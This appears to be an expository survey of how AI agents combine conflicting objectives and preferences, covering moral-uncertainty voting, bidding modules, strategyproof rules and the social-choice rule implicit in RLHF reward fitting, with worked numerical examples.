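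The stakes affect the agent's choice because the same σ applies to every value of X. If the classic version is reduced to a single choice between its two actions, with X equally likely to be any value from 1 to 10, σ is about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. When X is 10, switching gains 9 / 2.6 = 3.5 on the utilitarian scale and loses 1 / 0.5 = 2 on the deontological one, so the agent switches if its credence in utilitarianism is above 37%. When X is 2, the credence has to be above 84%.

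In the experiments, variance voting responded to the stakes in the classic version and often chose to switch in the double one. In another version, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the man. When the modules used Q-learning, which assumes that each theory will control the next action, the agent often lied and then didn't push, a result that neither theory favours. It hardly ever did this when the modules used Sarsa.

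The doomsday button caused more trouble. Neither theory favours pressing it, and the agent never did, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had switched before. In the simplified calculation, the button raises utilitarianism's σ from 2.6 to about 140, but deontology's only from 0.5 to 4.5. With 10 people on the track, the credence in utilitarianism that the agent needs to switch rises from 37% to 78%. Someone who wanted the agent to do nothing could therefore get that result by adding the button. Adding it did not affect Nash voting.

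A designer could delete the button from the list because both theories rank it last, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that this stops working once the agent has a little credence in a theory that favours pressing it.

Variance voting also doesn't protect against a person who writes a false reward function. Multiplying all of deontology's values by ten changes nothing, but changing their pattern can. Take the double version as a single choice, with equal credences and X = 5. Suppose someone changes deontology's values for pushing, switching and doing nothing from −4, −1, 0 to −1, −1, 0. Leaving out the averages, which don't affect the choice, the totals are:

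| Action | Total with true values | Total with false values |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −2.79 | −2.56 |
| Switch | −1.46 | −3.00 |
| Do nothing | −2.19 | −2.19 |

As the writer intended, the false values make the agent do nothing instead of switching. But if X is 8, doing nothing scores −3.50 and the agent pushes the man, which is last in deontology's true ranking.

Ecoffet and Lehman ran each experiment only once, and several results depended on when training stopped. When results were unstable, they published the one they judged most representative of the equilibrium. Nash voting never settled when they combined two dilemmas per episode with the double trolley problem. The two flaws of Nash voting have a clear explanation, so they probably don't depend on the particular run, but the exact credences at which the agent changed its choice are less reliable.

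### Modules that bid for control

A fixed bidding budget encourages a policy to spend all of it. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) instead subtracts a penalty for each bid from the bidder's own reward. Each objective has its own policy, and every few steps all the policies bid for control of the agent. The highest bidder controls it until the next auction. In one version only the winner is penalized, and in the other every bidder is.

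A module's best bid depends on its control gain, which is its expected return if it wins the auction minus its expected return if it loses to the rival that would serve it worst. Suppose the gains for speed, safety and energy use are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, bids are whole numbers from 0 to 6, and each point bid carries a penalty of 0.1. Safety could win by bidding 6, but the penalty of 0.6 would exceed its gain of 0.2. Speed can bid 3 and still benefit from winning, since the penalty of 0.3 is less than its gain of 0.5.

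Shabadi and Mallik prove that when only the winner pays, the objective with the largest gain wins in any equilibrium without random bids. This holds if its gain exceeds the second-largest by more than the cost of one point, and if the highest allowed bid costs more than any objective could gain. When everyone pays and there are at least three objectives, the equilibrium requires random bids. The objective with the largest gain G₁ then wins with probability 1 − G₂/(2G₁), where G₂ is the second-largest gain. For speed, this probability is 1 − 0.2/1.0 = 80%.

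They tested the auctions on a robot that tries to feed each of eight wandering cats before it leaves, and on two Atari games in which every enemy ship is a separate objective. The cat score is the number of cats fed minus the number missed. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

| Method | Cats | Assault | Air Raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner pays | 49 | 556 | 3,903 |
| Everyone pays | 73 | 577 | 3,870 |
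| One policy for all objectives | −14 at best | 359 | 3,549 |
| Deep W-learning | −10 | 311 | 2,438 |

Deep W-learning also trains a policy for each objective but chooses between them with learned urgency scores. When Shabadi and Mallik removed the penalty for bidding from the cat task, every module overbid and the score fell. When they set the penalty too high, the modules mostly stopped bidding.

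Some of the improvement has causes other than the auction. In Assault most bids were zero, so a random tie-break usually decided which policy took control. The advantage there probably comes from giving each ship its own policy. Separate policies also made it easy to reward the robot for approaching a particular cat, while the single policy needed a rough substitute, such as a reward for approaching the nearest cat.

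The auction also doesn't count how many objectives would gain from the same action. An isolated cat with a gain of 0.5 beats seven cats in the opposite corner with gains of 0.2 each, even though their gains total 1.4. Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge this and suggest adding something like a majority vote. The outcome also depends on the units of reward. All the objectives in these tests were of the same kind, but if an engineer multiplied the rewards for speed by ten and left those for safety alone, the speed objective could bid ten times as much.

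### Payments, chance and secrecy

People can pay for influence with money instead of reward. In the best-known scheme, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each person pays what their report costs everyone else. Suppose the main road is worth €5 a trip to the café, while the footpath is worth €3 to the residents and €1 to the robot's owner. The robot takes the main road, and the café pays €4, the amount the others lose. If the road were worth only €3 to the café, falsely claiming €5 would lose it €1, because it would still pay €4. People must be able to value routes in money and have money to spend, so the scheme can favour the rich.

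Choosing at random can also remove the incentive to misreport an objective's ranking. Under a random dictatorship, the agent picks one objective with probability equal to its share of the weight and follows that objective's ranking. A report affects the outcome only when its objective is picked, and then the true ranking gives that objective its best result. Gibbard proved in 1978 that chance makes few other strategyproof rules possible. Any such rule must be a random mixture of rules that allow only two outcomes and rules that let one voter choose from a fixed set.

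Ecoffet and Lehman describe two dangers of random dictatorship. If one theory scores three actions 0, 99 and 100 and another scores them 100, 99 and 0, the agent never takes the middle action, which is almost perfect for both. And if a theory with 0.1% credence favours a disastrous action, an agent that draws a new dictator at every step has a 63% chance of taking it within 1,000 steps. Drawing once for the agent's whole lifetime would reduce this risk, but many teams may deploy such agents, and each change of credences would require another draw.

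A simpler defence is for the robot to compare routes in a random order that nobody knows in advance, so that nobody can arrange for their favourite to enter last. With three routes in a cycle and equal weights, each route then wins a third of the time. But when the fourth route, D, is on the list, the robot takes D under two of the 24 possible orders, even though B dominates it. Keeping the order secret also doesn't stop someone from adding options.

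### Restricting what people can ask for

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that voters may submit any ranking. If the robot is setting only its cruising speed and the objectives' favourite settings are 30, 45 and 70, it can choose the median, 45. Reporting 100 instead of 70 gains the third objective nothing, because the median is still 45. If the robot used the average instead, the same misreport would raise the speed from 48 to 58.

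With two dials, such as speed and detour length, the robot can take the median on each dial separately. This remains strategyproof as long as an objective's best setting on one dial doesn't depend on the setting of the other. But in 1983 Kim Border and James Jordan proved that if the best speed can depend on the length of the detour, any strategyproof rule that respects a unanimous favourite has a dictator.

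*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to systems that learn a reward function from people's choices between pairs of outputs. It shows that one strategic person can almost completely ruin the result of an existing method by exaggerating a preference about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

Without restrictions, requiring strategyproofness can also greatly reduce the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* people, a strategyproof method can in the worst case achieve no more than 1/*k* of the best possible average reward. Suppose one of ten people is a dictator, whose favourite output the method always chooses. That output is worth 1 to the dictator and nothing to the others, while another is worth 0.99 to the dictator and 1 to everyone else. The method chooses the first output,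 for an average reward of 0.1, when the second would have given 0.999.

Their own method estimates how much each person values each feature, takes the median for every feature, and allows for errors by using a cautious estimate of the total reward. It isn't perfectly strategyproof, but the most a person can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons each person makes. The result also approaches the best possible one as the number of people and the number of comparisons from each person grow. The guarantee requires that the system can adjust the average level of every feature independently, like the robot's two dials. A system that can't give longer answers without also making them more technical doesn't meet that condition.

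## What rule does a model follow when it is trained on many people's preferences?

Developers usually train language models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers. They show a rater two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters often disagree, but each answer gets only one score, so fitting the reward model combines their preferences by some rule, even if nobody chose one.

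### How comparisons become a reward

The usual formula comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

A lead of 1 point gives a probability of 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. The developer looks for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

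The formula suits raters who have the same tastes and sometimes make mistakes. Suppose instead that 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. None of the raters ever makes a mistake, and they compare each pair equally often.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Share predicted by the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

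The fitted rewards are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. Only the differences between rewards matter, so C's can be set to 0. B gets the highest reward, even though a majority prefers A to each of the other options.

This happens because the best fit makes each answer's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual win rates. If A's predicted total were too low, raising A's reward slightly would improve the fit. The actual totals are 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. An answer with a higher reward always has a higher predicted total, so the rewards must follow the order of these totals, which are the answers' average Borda scores.

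Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this holds whenever there is "hidden context", meaning anything, such as the rater's identity, that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input. Their proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any answer.

In the second stage, the developer trains the language model to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If the model used to give answer *y* with probability π₀(*y*), the best policy gives it with probability proportional to π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/λ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model starts by giving A, B and C equally often, the best policy with λ = 1 gives B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. With λ = 0.1, it gives B 95% of the time.

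### What the reward depends on

B's lead depends on C, which is nobody's first choice. If raters compared only A and B, A would get the higher reward. Including C helps B because B's win rate against C is 40 percentage points higher than A's. If the developer draws the two answers in each comparison independently, and A and B are equally common, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a fifth of the answers drawn. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives the same example with colours, in which adding green makes red overtake blue.

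Adding near-copies of an answer can change the result for the same reason. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) credit Ariel Procaccia and colleagues with a weighted version of the fit that is robust to such copies.

The fit can also fail to reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose that including this information is worth −1 point to 80% of users and 10 points to the other 20%. It is worth 1.2 points on average, but answers that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so including it lowers an answer's reward. If raters always choose the answer they value more, no method can reliably rank answers by average value from their comparisons,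 even with unlimited data.

The objective a rater judges by can also be hidden context. Anthropic, an AI developer, published a dataset in which raters judged some pairs of answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. In 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness judgements, one on the harmlessness judgements and one on both. They tested the models on answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer.

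| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Their remedy estimates a spread of scores for each answer and uses the low end as the reward. Like max-min, this penalizes an answer that is very helpful but also harmful. The better of two versions, trained on both parts, scored the harmful answer higher in 13.4% of cases and agreed with raters on helpfulness in 66.2% of cases. The experiment tested only reward models, not the answers of a chatbot trained with them.

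### Reversing a unanimous preference

The Borda count never ranks B above A if everyone prefers A to B. But a reward model must also score answers that no rater has seen, so it can't just store a separate score for each answer. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that describe each answer by a list of features and score it by a weighted sum of them. Such a model can't produce every ranking. For example, if there is only one feature and three answers have the values 0, 1 and 2 for it, the model can rank them in that order or the reverse, but not in any of the other four orders.

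Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fitting can then reverse a preference that every rater shares. Their proof uses three answers and a near-copy of each:

| Answer | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | 1 |
| *a*′ | 1.99 | 1 |
| *b* | 1 | 1 |
| *b*′ | 0.99 | 1 |
| *c* | 0 | 0 |
| *c*′ | −0.01 | 0.005 |

Suppose three quarters of raters give the features weights of 1 and 3, and the rest give them weights of −1 and 0. Both groups prefer *c*′ to *c*, the first because of the second feature and the second because of the first. The best fit has weights of about 0.76 and 0, so it ranks *c* above *c*′. The large differences between the three original answers determine the weights almost entirely, and getting a tiny difference wrong hardly affects the fit. (The published proof gives the first group weights that don't match its ranking, an error that Nasipuri and colleagues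 say can be corrected.)

The fit also violates pairwise majority consistency, which requires the reward to rank every pair as the majority does if those majority preferences form a ranking that the reward model can produce. Here the majority's ranking is *a*, *a*′, *b*, *b*′, *c*′, *c*, and weights of 1 and 3 produce it.

The proof covers a wide class of fitting methods, but it shows only that reversals are possible, and the one in the proof is tiny. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical. Their own rule counts how many rivals each answer beats by majority. It then fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the answer with the highest count among those that a weighted sum can put there without reversing a unanimous preference. This rule satisfies both conditions, as long as a weighted sum could produce each rater's own ranking.

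According to Nasipuri and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy proved in 2026 that replacing the weighted sum with a polynomial of limited degree doesn't remove the problem. They also found that sufficiently balanced comparisons protect unanimous preferences, but not majority ones. Nasipuri and colleagues allow each answer a small correction to its weighted sum. These corrections don't help with new answers, so their practical method penalises the mistakes the weighted sum makes without them. On a dataset with judgements from identified raters, it violated the two conditions 16.12% less often than Bradley–Terry fitting with the same features. This result too is about reward scores, and may not carry over to a language model's answers.

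### Training without a reward score

In Nash learning from human feedback, the developer skips the reward score and looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced the method, and Gokul Swamy and colleagues developed a variant. Training compares the model's answers with an opponent's. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that such methods approximate maximal lotteries, the rule that lets an agent choose its route at random when the preferences among routes form a cycle.

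In the 60/40 example, the method chooses A whether or not C is present. If the raters' preferences form a perfectly balanced cycle, it gives each answer equally often, whereas chance differences in training could make standard RLHF favour one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report that, in controlled experiments, their method followed majorities and handled cycles and irrelevant options better than standard RLHF.

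*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) distinguishes cycles in majority preferences that leave no overall winner from cycles that still leave one. For example, a majority may prefer A to each of B, C and D, while the majority preferences among those three form a cycle. No reward score can match all of these preferences, but Nash learning still chooses A.

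But always choosing A gives 40% of raters the answer they like least, whereas nobody ranks B last. Nash learning also doesn't help the low-income students, because 80% of users prefer answers without the grant information.

### How much average welfare can each method lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the methods by the average utility they give users. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best available average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A method with a distortion of 2 can lose half of the best available average utility.

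They assume that each user values each answer between 0 and 1 and prefers *x* to *y* with probability σ(β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))). A higher β means that choices follow utilities more reliably. The main results are for a single question and unlimited comparisons. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

*K* = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. If a user picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and *K* is about 2.34.

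Some loss is unavoidable because people's choices understate how strong their strongest preferences are. With β at 4.6, suppose 19% of users value answer A at 1 and all others at 0, while 81% value A at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The first group chooses A over another answer 99% of the time and the second group 39%, so A wins about half of its comparisons. Comparisons between the other answers also split evenly. Nobody can therefore tell from the comparisons that A has a higher average utility (0.19) than the others (0.08).

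Nash learning achieves a distortion of exactly *K*, however the developer selects the pairs and however far the model may move from its earlier behaviour. If the model can move freely, RLHF's distortion is at most *K*², which is about 5.5 in the example. When β is large, this distortion is at least roughly β. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model without a separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

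RLHF can do much worse if the model has to stay close to its earlier behaviour. Suppose 96% of users value answers A, B and C at 0.22, 0 and 1, and the other 4% value them at 0, 1 and 0. Nearly all comparisons involve C, but the model hardly ever gave C before training and can't change enough to give it often. A and B both usually lose to C, but B wins slightly more often than A (4.9% of the time against 4.6%) because the small group chooses B so reliably. B therefore gets the higher reward, and the model learns to give B, which has an average utility of 0.04, instead of A, which has 0.21. The possible loss grows exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit if the two answers in a comparison aren't drawn independently.

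This example requires that many of the compared answers be ones the model rarely gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the answers come from the model's own earlier policy. They also point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare anonymous language models, fits its comparison data the same way RLHF does. It shows new and highly ranked models more often, and this choice of pairs could distort its ranking.

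### The case for a single reward

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove a result in favour of a single reward. Suppose each rater's value for an answer is the average value plus a random deviation. If the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, the fitted reward ranks answers by their average value, under mild conditions. This assumption about the deviations is plausible when raters want much the same thing and differ mostly by chance. It fails in the Pell Grant example, because opinions differ far more about answers that mention the grant than about other answers.

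Choosing B over A, the majority's favourite, can also be right. Suppose the 60% value A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the 40% value them at 0, 1 and 0.5. The average is then 0.94 for B and 0.6 for A. If the 60% valued B at only 0.1, A would have the higher average, but the rankings would be the same. The Borda count also limits the influence of extreme preferences. This limit harms low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

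The conflict with majority rule may depend on how developers collect their data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does follow majority preferences when a single person judges each comparison. But in such data the 60/40 split over A and B would appear as one person's choice, so a model can match the data without matching what most people prefer.

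A single reward is also simpler because the developer can pool everyone's comparisons without finding out which group each user belongs to. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that pooling may be one reason language models' answers can feel like a safe average. Such an answer may be fine for a recipe but poor for advice on paying for college.

### Keeping objectives or groups apart

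A developer can instead keep more of the disagreement in the model. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) consider one expert with several objectives. When comparing two options, the expert may prefer one, call them equally good, or call them incomparable because each is better on a different objective. The fitted model has a separate reward for each objective.

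Suppose one driving plan is 4 points better on speed and 4 points worse on safety. A Bradley–Terry model that added the two scores would treat the plans as equal. Drago and colleagues' model makes "incomparable" more likely the more the differences vary across objectives, and with typical settings it gives that label a probability of about 99% here. However, the fitting problem is no longer convex, so a search can stop at a solution that isn't the best. Drago and colleagues prove that this is true of every model that handles all four labels sensibly.

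*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to groups of people. Each person compares sequences of actions overall and on each value, such as safety. The algorithm learns one reward per value for the whole society. It also sorts people into clusters, each with its own policy and weights for the values. For a delivery robot, everyone might share one measure of safety, but the residents might give it more weight than the café does.

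Two measures help choose the number of clusters. Representativeness is the average share of a person's comparisons that their cluster's ranking reproduces. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar clusters disagree. In the 60/40 example, the single ranking B, A, C has a representativeness of 67%, and A, B, C has 73%. Using two clusters raises representativeness to 100% and gives a conciseness of 67%. Splitting one of them into two identical clusters would reduce conciseness to zero without increasing representativeness.

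The method assumes that people largely agree on what each value means and that a weighted sum can describe their preferences. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested it in two simulated environments, not on a language model. They note that it needs more data for new users than some methods for personalising language models.

If everyone has to use the same model, the developer still needs a rule for combining the groups. One approach, which Gölz and colleagues trace to two papers from 2024, learns a reward for each group and applies max-min. Suppose each group's reward is its Borda points. If the model always gives B, the 60% group gets 1 point and the 40% group gets 2. If it gives A a third of the time and B otherwise, both groups average 1.33, so max-min chooses that mixture. It would make the same choice if the second group were only 1% of raters. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims instead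 to match the groups' sizes, which would mean giving A 60% of the time and B 40%. On the same judgements, standard RLHF favours B, Nash learning chooses A, and these two methods mix A and B in different proportions.
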